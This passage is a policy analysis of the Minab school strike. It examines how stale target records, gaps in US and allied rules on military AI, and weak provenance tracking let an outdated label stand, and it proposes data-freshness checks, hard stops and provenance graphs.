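Software can also raise the standard for precautions. Once a computer can roughly compare old and new satellite images of every building on a list in minutes, skipping that comparison is harder to defend. Bo argues that planners using systems like Maven can choose which datasets feed the recommendations, and that the systems can flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would itself be a failure of precautions. That conclusion depends on planners having had better data to choose, which nobody has confirmed for Minab.

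### American targeting instructions

The joint doctrine and instructions turn these broad duties into specific procedures, such as the 90-day limit on the age of images used for civilian-harm estimates. The analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite said that internal rules also require developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. The analyst added that only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of possible targets in Iran had ever been fully developed, and that the agency updated even those far more slowly than it should have.

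This amounts to a data-freshness rule with a very long interval. Even a five-year cycle would have required at least one review of the Minab record after the school's fence was built and before the strike. Reviewers left the label unchanged each time, and more frequent reviews would not have helped if they had kept doing so.

These documents bind people inside the armed forces to different degrees. Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are orders to the staffs they cover. Commanders should follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The military checks compliance itself, through the chain of command, inspectors general and inquiries after something has gone wrong, and an injured family cannot sue over a breach of the 90-day rule.

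Information about which versions of the rules are in force is partly secret. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language report on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. Outsiders can't tell whether the new version tightened, loosened or kept the rules on old evidence.

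It is also unclear how far legal review still provides a separate check. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, notes reports that the Pentagon has used AI to evaluate whether attacks in Iran would be legal. Software that works only from the target folder will probably repeat the folder's errors in its legal assessment, whereas a critical lawyer may notice how old the evidence is.

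### The "traceable" principle

In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability requires "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation", and staff who have an appropriate understanding of the AI they work with.

This principle is the closest American policy comes to a provenance requirement. Read narrowly, it requires engineers to be able to say which images they used to train a model, while a wider reading requires that an officer looking at a recommended target be able to see that its label came from, say, a 2013 satellite photograph. The principle covers the department's deployment of AI as well as its development, which favours the wider reading. But it contains no procedure for tracing a single target record and no penalty for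 failing to do so, so the narrow reading is easier to adopt in practice.

Congress has given the principles some support. In the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including their compliance with the ethical principles (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, according to the analysis *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year in the department, so Maven should certainly qualify. However, Congress set no standard that a model must meet, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in his AI strategy of January 2026 that "speed wins".

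The Pentagon is also making Maven a formal programme with its own budget line, a change it planned to complete by the end of September 2026. A memo of 9 March, reported by Bloomberg (2026), promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability for the system's performance. Such testing would help show how often Maven mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, but it will not reveal a wrong function code in a database maintained by someone else unless the testers look specifically for stale records.

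### Directive 3000.09 and the software outside it

Public debate has centred on Directive 3000.09, the autonomy policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand, and that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

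New autonomous weapons go through two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary may waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military ...". Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that identifies the weapon and gives the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

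The waiver therefore concerns the approval of a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. It doesn't cover a decision to strike a particular building despite old data, and a notice to Congress would contain nothing about individual strikes.

The directive's scope is a bigger limitation. The purpose clause of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) limits it to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven carries no explosive and leaves the choice of target to a person, and a cruise missile strikes only where someone has sent it, so neither is an autonomous weapon, even if the officer who approves the target spends ten seconds on the decision.

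The directive arguably reaches further. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for functions that find possible targets, point them out to operators and prioritise them, as much of Maven does. The Pentagon could treat Maven as part of the weapon systems it serves, especially as an officer can order a strike from the same screen. Even then, Maven would probably avoid the senior reviews, because weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are generally exempt. Testing rules would apply. So would the duty of users to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, which is summarised in the department's own account of the revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). None of these rules sets an age limit for evidence. Using the directive to prevent another Minab would mean adding new requirements as well as widening its scope, and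 bills before Congress address both.

Critics, too, have tended to focus on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of these weapons. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a wholesale overhaul. Both positions are reasonable for weapons that choose their own targets, but such weapons were not the problem at Minab.

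In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst named Clark says that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. When software takes over part of their work, some of those checks disappear even though no written rule has changed. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, thinks that the use of AI in planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

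### The 2026 memorandum and its waivers

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff. This restriction was one of the few American rules that dealt directly with targeting software, and the public part of the new memorandum does not replace it.

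Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects to the memorandum on that ground. The memorandum's assurance section still requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and tested. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The passage does not mention foreign civilians near a target.

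The only waiver in the memorandum's public text is for contracts. Agencies must stop working with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to disable an AI system that the military depends on. The head of an agency may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver gives nobody a new power to skip checks on a target, but the policy makes it harder for suppliers to limit how the military uses their systems, because they are not allowed to keep the power to block that use.

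A separate policy on AI in national security systems, which officials were to issue within 90 days, could still allow broader waivers. That policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules allow a chief AI officer to waive safeguards for a particular use after a written assessment. A classified annex was due by the same date and may contain targeting rules.

Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

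### Allied and international rules

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the duty to verify binds its forces by treaty. Its defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across the ministry's work, including decision-support software, so it avoids the American directive's gap in scope. JSP 936 makes named senior officers responsible for how each organisation uses AI, but it is an internal rule about systems and sets no fixed age limit for the evidence behind a target. The Protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, though lawyers disagree about whether this covers targeting software.

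NATO's principles for responsible AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability", but they cover AI in general and are not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding and backed by fines, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not apply to a system like Maven when armed forces use it.

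The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it should train staff to avoid automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and should make data sources auditable by defence personnel. Its text comes closer to the proposed requirements than Directive 3000.09 does, but it is only a pledge, and no outside body checks whether governments keep it.

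The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced similar texts. The 2024 summit in Seoul agreed a "Blueprint for Action" that keeps people responsible for the use of AI. At the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Separate UN talks in Geneva deal with lethal autonomous weapons and so largely leave out software that only makes recommendations. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the whole framework "contested and incomplete". It is certainly contested on autonomous weapons, but on stale target records it is mostly incomplete, since hardly any of these texts mention the subject.

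The table covers the public texts, and "partly" means that an instrument contains a general duty or covers only some cases.

| Instrument | Fresh data | Provenance | Human review | Decision record | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | Partly: verify as far as feasible, no age limit | No | Partly: planners and commanders must verify | No | Yes; the treaty binds members, custom binds all states | National inquiries, sometimes UN missions or courts |
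| US *Law of War Manual* | Partly: feasible precautions | No | Partly: good-faith decision by a commander | No | It states the Pentagon's view of binding law | Military lawyers and commanders |
| US joint doctrine and instructions | Partly: 90 days for some images; reportedly 3–5 years for developed targets | Partly: sources in target folders | Yes at validation and approval; vetting is optional | Partly: target folder | Inside the military, with exceptions | Chain of command, inspectors general |
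| Pentagon AI principles | No | Partly: auditable data sources | Partly: people stay responsible | Partly: system documentation | As department policy | The Pentagon; first major assessments due by 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Partly, through the AI principles | Partly: "appropriate" judgment over weapons | No | Inside the Pentagon; senior reviews can be waived | Senior officials; Congress receives notices |
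| NSPM-11 | No | No | No rule for individual targets | No | On federal agencies | White House and agency heads |
| UK JSP 936 | No fixed limit | Partly | Partly | Partly: system documentation | Inside the defence ministry | The ministry |
| NATO principles | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Each ally |
| EU AI Act | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not for purely military use | Nobody, for purely military use |
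| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Partly: auditable data sources | Partly: training against automation bias | Partly: system documentation | No | Each government |
| REAIM and UN General Assembly texts | No | No specific duty | Partly: human responsibility | No | No | Each government |

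## What would a mandatory data-freshness check involve?

On paper, the US military already has something close to a mandatory data-freshness check. The Joint Staff's 2016 instruction *Target Development Standards*, which a later edition may have replaced, tells each command to set its own age limit for the targets on its lists. When a target passes the limit, staff should remove it and notify the officer responsible for validating it. The target can return only after being vetted and validated again.

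If Central Command had set a reasonable limit and enforced it, the school in Minab would probably have come off the list. The command's limit, if it had one, is not public. The instruction leaves the number to each command, so even a limit of ten years would comply. Staff should also monitor listed targets continually, but the instruction advises them to vet a current target again only after somebody has observed a significant change in how the site is used. A change that nobody has observed would therefore not prompt new vetting.

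CNN's sources said that the target databases, MIDB and its successor, MARS, also showed that Iranian target data needed updating before use, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A mandatory check would therefore have to improve on the existing rules by measuring the data's age from the right date and blocking any target that fails.

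### Which date counts?

Suppose a satellite photographed a building beside a naval depot in March 2016. An analyst studied the picture that April and recorded the building as a torpedo workshop. In 2022 a clerk corrected the spelling of the depot's name, and in 2025 a reviewer confirmed that the entry was complete and still valid. In December 2026 the record is about one year old measured from its revalidation, four years old measured from its last edit, and more than ten years old measured from the photograph. A commander can judge how long the navy has had to move out only from the age of the photograph.

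The date of the assessment also needs its own field, because analysts sometimes return to old pictures. If an analyst had re-examined the 2016 photograph in 2023, knowing more about what torpedo workshops look like, the judgment might have improved, but it would still have described the building as it was in 2016.

American records have not kept these dates distinct. The Joint Staff standards require each text entry about a target to carry a "Date of Last Information", defined as the date when somebody created or revised the entry. Correcting a spelling mistake could therefore move an entry's date from 2016 to 2022. Commands measure their age limits from the intelligence cut-off date, usually the last day on which analysts took in new reports. This is better, but an analyst who searched in February 2026 and found nothing newer than the 2016 photograph could honestly enter February 2026 as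 the cut-off date.

A recent revalidation date can be just as misleading. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. Kaine was relying on press reports, and nobody has published the reviews. If the reviewers only reread the file, revalidation made the label no more likely to be correct.

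Even a reviewer who looks at a new picture may check only whether the building is still there, which is not enough. When other organisations do detailed target work for a command, the Joint Staff requires a statement that each facility "is still present/has been verified". A reviewer could have truthfully signed the first half of that statement for the building in Minab in 2026, because it was still present.

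A better rule would reset the recorded age of a target's data only if the reviewer cited evidence, collected since the last review, of the site's current use. Otherwise the system would log that someone had reread the file and leave the age unchanged. It would also need separate dates for the target's location, its function and the civilians nearby. A new image can confirm a building's location without showing who works inside, so the check should use the date of the oldest evidence that the case for the strike depends on.

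### How old is too old?

The right age limit for a target entry depends on how often that kind of place changes and how many civilians a mistake would put at risk. Developments Today, a website that credits its article to Defense News, describes a proposal for a 30-day limit but doesn't say who made it, so the figure is useful only as an illustration. The rule as described would be mild, because an entry older than 30 days could still go forward after human review, which people should be giving every target American forces select anyway.

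A simple way to compare limits on the age of evidence is to assume that 2 per cent of sites change use each year, at a steady rate. The chance that a site has changed use in the t years since the evidence was collected is then 1 − e^(−0.02t). That chance is 0.16 per cent after 30 days, about 2 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after five years and 18 per cent after ten.

The 2 per cent figure is invented. Many of the changed sites would be empty or would have passed to another military unit, so the share that had become schools or clinics would be far below 18 per cent. The model also assumes that the original label was right, which was not true of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The rate of change is unlikely to stay steady in a war, when families move into empty buildings and troops take over schools. If 20 per cent of sites changed each year, even a 30-day-old record would have a 1.6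 per cent chance of being out of date.

The military could measure the share of records that are wrong, rather than guess it, by picking 400 at random and rechecking each one thoroughly. At two hours a record, five analysts could do this in a month. If 18 per cent of the sample were wrong, the share across all records would very likely be within about four percentage points of that. Grouping the results by age and type of site would show roughly how quickly each kind of record goes out of date, though the smaller groups would need larger samples.

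A commander can also use the formula to set an age limit for records. If r is the yearly rate of change and p is the chance of an outdated record that the commander will tolerate, the limit in years is −ln(1 − p) / r, or roughly p / r when p is small. With a rate of 2 per cent and a tolerance of 1 in 200, the limit is 91 days. This is close to the Joint Chiefs' 90-day limit for images in civilian-harm estimates, but only because of the rate assumed here.

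The rates and tolerances in this table are invented too.

| Kind of target | Assumed change per year | Tolerated chance of an outdated record | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway far from any homes | 0.5% | 1 in 100 | 2 years |
| Warehouse inside a remote base | 2% | 1 in 100 | 6 months |
| Building on the edge of a base, next to a town | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 7 days |
| Rented office in a city | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 days |

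The building next to a town has a shorter limit than the warehouse mainly because civilians are nearby. The tolerated risk is ten times lower, while the assumed rate of change is only two and a half times as high. In practice, a limit of four or seven days means checking again just before the strike, which seems reasonable for a building in a populated area. For a mobile missile launcher, the limit would be minutes.

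Some events should invalidate a record immediately, whatever its age. Examples include a new fence, a base closure or an analyst's note that the place looks like a school. At Minab, the fence would have triggered a recheck by 2016 and the note another in 2019.

The exact age limit probably mattered less at Minab than whether anyone looked at recent images. 袁 reports that a satellite image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the schoolyard. That image was between 59 and 89 days old when the missiles hit, so it would have met a 90-day limit. It isn't clear whether American planners had it.

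### How much work would it take?

If a command keeps 10,000 target records and each recheck takes two hours, rechecking all of them once takes 20,000 hours. An analyst works about 160 hours a month, so checking every record monthly would require 125 full-time analysts, and checking every record yearly would require about 10.

Under the same 2 per cent model, and assuming that every recheck catches every change, the results would look like this:

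| How often staff recheck each record | Full-time analysts | Outdated records at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 1 | about 940 |
| Every year | 10 | about 100 |
| Every month | 125 | about 8 |

Moving from a ten-year cycle to a yearly one would take nine more analysts and remove about 840 errors. Moving from yearly to monthly would take another 115 analysts and remove only about 90 more errors. Yearly checks therefore look well worth the extra staff, while monthly checks of everything look like a poor use of scarce analysts.

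But 10,000 records may be far too few for a large country. The former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite spoke of hundreds of thousands of possible targets in Iran alone. Checking 200,000 records once a year would take about 210 analysts for one country, and most of them would be working on places that nobody will ever attack.

The alternative is to recheck only the records that planners choose for a strike list. For the 1,000 or so targets of the first day in Iran, that would have taken 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 analysts. There was probably enough time, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war, as 25 senators pointed out in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). Later in the campaign, at about 340 targets a day, the work would have required roughly 57 analysts on 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, which is a lot for a neglected career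 field but small compared with the rest of the war effort.

The main difficulty is that planners may finish the list too late. According to 袁, CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last phase before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts short of time updated the "high-level" targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-level" targets, including the school, still had old data when the attack began.

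Starting with the missiles made military sense because a launcher can move and kill someone within the hour. But it left out the fixed buildings, where analysts were most likely to miss a school because of an outdated label. Under a mandatory rule, analysts could have worked in the same order, but the low-level targets would have stayed on hold until analysts checked them.

The intelligence agencies could not do all the checking through ordinary vetting. The Joint Staff standards give them ten working days to answer a routine request, or 48 hours for an urgent one, and recommend batches of about 20 targets. At that size, a thousand targets would make 50 batches, which would take 100 days to vet one at a time even under the urgent procedure. The agencies can presumably work on several batches at once, but the procedure was clearly designed for a slower war. A freshness check would have to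 be shorter, with the command's own analysts doing most of it and sending only the doubtful cases to the agencies.

The best arrangement is probably for staff to recheck buildings near civilians every year, remote sites less often, and everything on a strike list before approval. The yearly checks would also help with urgent strikes, because a building near civilians that staff add to the day's plan at short notice would at least have been checked within the past year.

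### The check, step by step

The invented trade school shows how the two hours might go.

Software first checks how old the evidence is. The target fails this check because all the evidence of torpedo repair dates from 2016, and the table above sets a limit of seven days for a building between a base and a town. The check takes almost no computing time, so it can run on every record every night.

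An analyst then asks for new imagery, preferably several pictures from different days and times. On a holiday or late in the evening, a school looks much like a workshop. A picture from a weekday morning might show students at the gate and no navy lorries in the yard.

The next step is to search open sources in the local language, such as online maps, local news, education ministry lists and social media, for signs of civilian use. The trade school, for example, probably advertises its courses. This search can find facts that satellite images cannot show, such as the Chinese embassy's new address in Belgrade. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the Minab site.

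Open sources can be wrong, and an enemy could mark an ammunition store as a kindergarten on a public map. A search result should therefore prompt human review rather than settle the matter alone. Finding nothing also proves little in a district where few institutions have websites.

The analyst then compares the new material with the evidence behind the old label. This requires provenance tracking, which links the record to that evidence. For the trade school, the analyst would find intercepted messages about repairs and a photograph of torpedo trailers, both from 2016. The trailers are gone from the new pictures, which is one reason to doubt the label. If nobody has intercepted a similar message since 2016, that is another.

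If the evidence still supports the label, the target passes, and the system updates the dates only for the facts that the analyst checked. If the evidence contradicts the label or is missing, a hard stop freezes the target. An authorised officer can then sign a waiver, which should cover one target, give a reason and expire after a day or two. Just before final approval, a shorter check would run using any images or reports that had arrived since the first one.

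A failed check should also lead to a correction in the database, or the next planning team will find the same torpedo workshop listed there. Under the 2016 standards, only the organisation assigned to a facility can change its official function. Anyone else who notices a discrepancy has to send that organisation a change request. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for reviewing a target after somebody raises a concern. A sensible procedure would be to freeze the target automatically while any change request is open, until the responsible organisation replies.

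The deadlines would have to be shorter too. When staff find a school or hospital near a target, the standards allow them up to 30 days after vetting to propose a separate record for it. In a war planned over a few weeks, the bombing could start before anyone has proposed the record.

### Warnings or hard stops?

Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike, which is a good reason to prefer hard stops. But most old records are still correct, which complicates the case for hard stops.

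In the 2 per cent model, if software flags records with ten-year-old evidence, about one in six of the flagged sites has changed, and analysts would spend about 11 hours on rechecks for each change they found. With one-year-old evidence, one site in 50 has changed, and finding each change takes about 100 hours. With 30-day-old evidence, one site in 600 has changed, and finding each change takes about 1,200 hours.

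A stricter age limit makes each alarm less likely to indicate a real change. A 30-day limit combined with a warning that officers can dismiss would probably work worst, because officers would see hundreds of alarms about buildings that had not changed and would reasonably stop reading them. A hard stop would prevent officers from dismissing alarms, but each one would then require two hours of work or a signature.

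Hospitals have met the same problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. In a trial at two American medical centres, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a block that was difficult for doctors to override. Doctors held back the second drug after 57 per cent of the alerts, compared with about 14 per cent under the usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

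Delay can also lead to deaths in war. If analysts take two days to recheck a missile depot, the enemy may fire the missiles in that time. This is a reason to use hard stops selectively. A target near civilians would get a short age limit and a hard stop, while a runway in the desert would get a longer limit and a warning. Contradictory evidence should trigger a hard stop for every target, because it is a much better sign of trouble than age alone. For example, an analyst's note that a naval building now looks like a school is stronger evidence of a problem than hundreds of automatic messages about old files.

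Some targets cannot be observed. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, but no satellite can show who is using a basement or a tunnel. A hard stop with no exceptions would let an enemy protect anything by putting it underground, but a blanket exemption for hidden targets would let commanders attack a supposed command post beneath a block of flats based on a ten-year-old report.

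A freshness check could treat "unable to observe" as a separate result that never counts as a pass. The Joint Staff vetting procedure is a useful model for this. An agency that has no information on a target must abstain and state why. If an agency does not reply, staff may not record the silence as an abstention, and they must tell the officer who validates the target.

Someone would then have to decide whether to grant a waiver. Old evidence may be good enough for a missile tunnel complex in an empty mountain range, since few civilians are likely to use it. For the basement under the flats, a waiver should require other recent evidence, such as intercepted messages or a trusted source. The system therefore needs waivers, although commanders in a hurry will be tempted to sign too many.

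### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence to show civilian activity around possible targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

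It is much less clear whether the new checks can stop anything. The summary gives no age limits and does not mention a block or a waiver. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders still decide whether to strike. That is reassuring about who is in control, but it also suggests that the new flags are still warnings. They should be more useful than the warnings before Minab because they point to a specific inconsistency, not just old data, but an officer in a hurry may still be able to ignore them.

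Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags the trade school and an analyst takes the building off this month's list, the database will still list the building as a torpedo workshop unless the responsible organisation changes the function code. Any other planning system that uses the database will receive the old label, and next year's planners will depend on Maven flagging the building again and on somebody reading the flag.

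The software also cannot compare a record with sources it cannot reach. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. Some targeting experts hope that connecting such systems and adding more AI will reduce errors, and the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents. An agent could search several databases for contradictions much faster than a person, but it would first need access to all of them.

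The people making these repairs may not have known all the lessons of the strike. In July, Cohen reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the attack, but that Central Command had restricted the findings to a handful of officers while US forces were still striking Iran. CNN's sources said the material could have helped other commanders avoid mistakes. The Pentagon also had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage because the incident needed a deeper inquiry by people with no role in the strike.

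Independence is a good reason to keep the agency from judging its own work, but a weaker reason to delay looking for other records with the same fault. The official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, so the school's record is unlikely to have been the only bad one. Analysts could have begun with buildings on the edges of Revolutionary Guard bases whose labels relied on evidence from before 2016. They would not have needed to know who was to blame, and ten analysts could have checked a few hundred such buildings in about two weeks.

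## What would provenance tracking involve?

A freshness check works only if an analyst can find the evidence behind the old label. Provenance tracking would keep that evidence, and the history of every later change, in the target's record.

A civilian standard for this already exists. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a way of describing provenance so that different computer systems can exchange it. It is a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The standard isn't specific to any field, so armed forces could use it for targets by adding their own categories.

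In PROV, an entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a photograph or a report. An activity, such as interpreting the photograph, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Arrows between them show, for example, that a report derives from a photograph or that a program acted on behalf of an officer. The result is a graph that a reader can follow from a conclusion back to its origins.

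Because an entity has fixed features, a thing that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car driven between two cities can be one entity before the trip and another after it. A building can likewise appear in the graph as one entity for March 2016 and another for December 2026. A photograph of the 2016 entity is then not evidence about the 2026 one until somebody gives a reason to think that nothing has changed.

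### One target as a graph

The invented trade school, which the database still lists as a torpedo workshop, might have this graph by December 2026.

| Item | Date | Derived from | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted message about torpedo repairs "at the depot" | February 2016 | Radio traffic | Listening station |
| Satellite image with torpedo trailers in the yard | March 2016 | Satellite pass | Imagery agency |
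| Assessment: the building is "probably" the torpedo workshop | April 2016 | The message and the image | An analyst |
| Database record: torpedo workshop | April 2016, edited 2022, reviewed 2025 | The assessment | The same analyst, then a clerk and a reviewer |
| Summary: "Imagery, intercepts and the official database confirm torpedo repair" | December 2026 | The message, the assessment and the record | A language model, run by a second analyst |
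| Recommendation to strike | December 2026 | The summary and the record | Targeting software, run for an operations officer |

An officer who sees only the last two rows sees a target that appears to have three confirmations. Tracing the arrows back takes about a minute and leads to only one photograph and one message, both more than ten years old. No arrows lead from new evidence to the 2022 edit or the 2025 review, so neither added any evidence.

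The graph also shows a weak step in the original reasoning. The message was about the depot and did not identify a building. The analyst chose this building because of the trailers in the yard, so the whole case depends on a single photograph. If the navy had merely parked the trailers there, the label was wrong from the start. The analyst knew this was possible and wrote "probably", but the word is missing from the database record and from everything after it.

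PROV treats a running program as a kind of agent that can act for a person, who keeps some of the responsibility. The entry for the summary would name both the model's version and the analyst who ran it. It could also include the "plan", the steps an agent meant to follow, which here would be the analyst's instruction to the model. If the analyst had asked the model to summarise the evidence that the building is a naval target, that would be a good reason to distrust the summary.

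Investigators can follow the arrows forwards too. If they found that the imagery agency had put the wrong coordinates on the 2016 photograph, they could list every other target that depended on it. Software can also look for impossible histories, such as an assessment older than the photograph it is based on. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, one of PROV's companion documents sets out such validity rules, and another covers links between separately kept sets of provenance.

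Even a perfect provenance graph would not show the trade school, because nobody has collected evidence of it. It would show only that the evidence for striking the building is old and limited, which should prompt someone to check the building.

### Where the existing sourcing rules stop

American intelligence agencies already have provenance rules for written analysis. Under the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 206, analytic reports that the agencies circulate must cite and describe their sources. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how reliable the sources are and how uncertain the conclusion is, and to separate evidence from assumptions. They should consider, among other factors, the age of the information and whether it is still current.

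The April 2016 assessment would fall under these rules. The problem arises when somebody enters it in a database, because a five-digit function code can't express "probably". The record can also hold text, but planners looking for torpedo workshops search by the code. A fairly easy reform would be to stop anyone saving a function code without a confidence level and a link to the assessment behind it. Planners could then search for confirmed workshops and see the doubtful ones separately.

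The Belgrade embassy strike shows why such a link matters. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet told Congress that officials had reviewed the target at three CIA meetings without anyone explaining or questioning how the officer had located it. The CIA then sent the target package to the military with no cautionary language, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff had little reason to check the location again.

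### One source counted twice

Suppose two checks on target records each miss 10 per cent of errors. If they fail independently, together they miss 1 per cent, or 10 of every 1,000 wrong records. But if both rely on the same faulty database entry, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed, and up to 100 of every 1,000 get through.

Most real cases lie between fully independent and perfectly correlated checks. If two checks each miss a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10 per cent and ρ is 0.5, both checks miss 55 of every 1,000 errors. Even when ρ is 0.1, both miss 19, nearly twice the 10 that independent checks would both miss.

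Adding reviewers helps much less than it seems to if they all read the same folder. If each check misses one error in ten, five independent checks would together miss one in 100,000, but five that all miss the same errors would still miss one in ten. Nobody has published how correlated these misses are in American targeting checks, but the military could measure this in exercises by planting a few hundred records with known errors and counting how often two checks miss the same ones.

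Double counting also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose the odds are even at first that the building is a workshop, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if it is a workshop than if it is not. One piece raises the probability to 80 per cent, two independent pieces raise it to 94 per cent and three raise it to 98 per cent. The model's summary appears to contain three independent pieces. But the database record only copies the analyst's conclusion, and the message fits any building in the depot, so the probability that the building was a workshop in 2016 is closer to 80 per cent, and its use may have changed since then.

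In the Belgrade case, the reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that a mapping-agency analyst had put into a database. Both sets contained the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it. Tenet called this a circular process, vulnerable to a "single point of data base failure". The separate search for nearby embassies failed in a similar way, because the databases all had the same outdated address for the Chinese embassy. Officials at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* said that the 1997 map most people used also had the outdated address, and showed an unidentified building at the target.

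American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and some intelligence employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted these independent sources about the target.

Software can reduce this problem by counting origins instead of documents. It would trace every item in the folder back as far as the graph goes and treat items with the same origin as one source. The trade school's folder would then carry the label "two origins, latest March 2016". The method would still miss connections that the graph doesn't record, such as two informants repeating the same rumour.

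The same test should apply to the AI checks that, according to The Yeshiva World, Central Command expanded after the Minab strike. The software could add a great deal if it searches recent images and local websites, but it adds little if it only rereads the official record. Running a second language model over the same folder also adds less than it appears to, since both models would be reading the same old evidence. A proposal in Congress to require a source other than AI would not ensure newer evidence either, because a clerk's ten-year-old database entry would meet the requirement.

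### Corrections that do not travel

Someone often knows that a target record is wrong. The analyst's 2019 note on the Minab school stayed in a separate program, and people raised their doubts about the Belgrade target by telephone.

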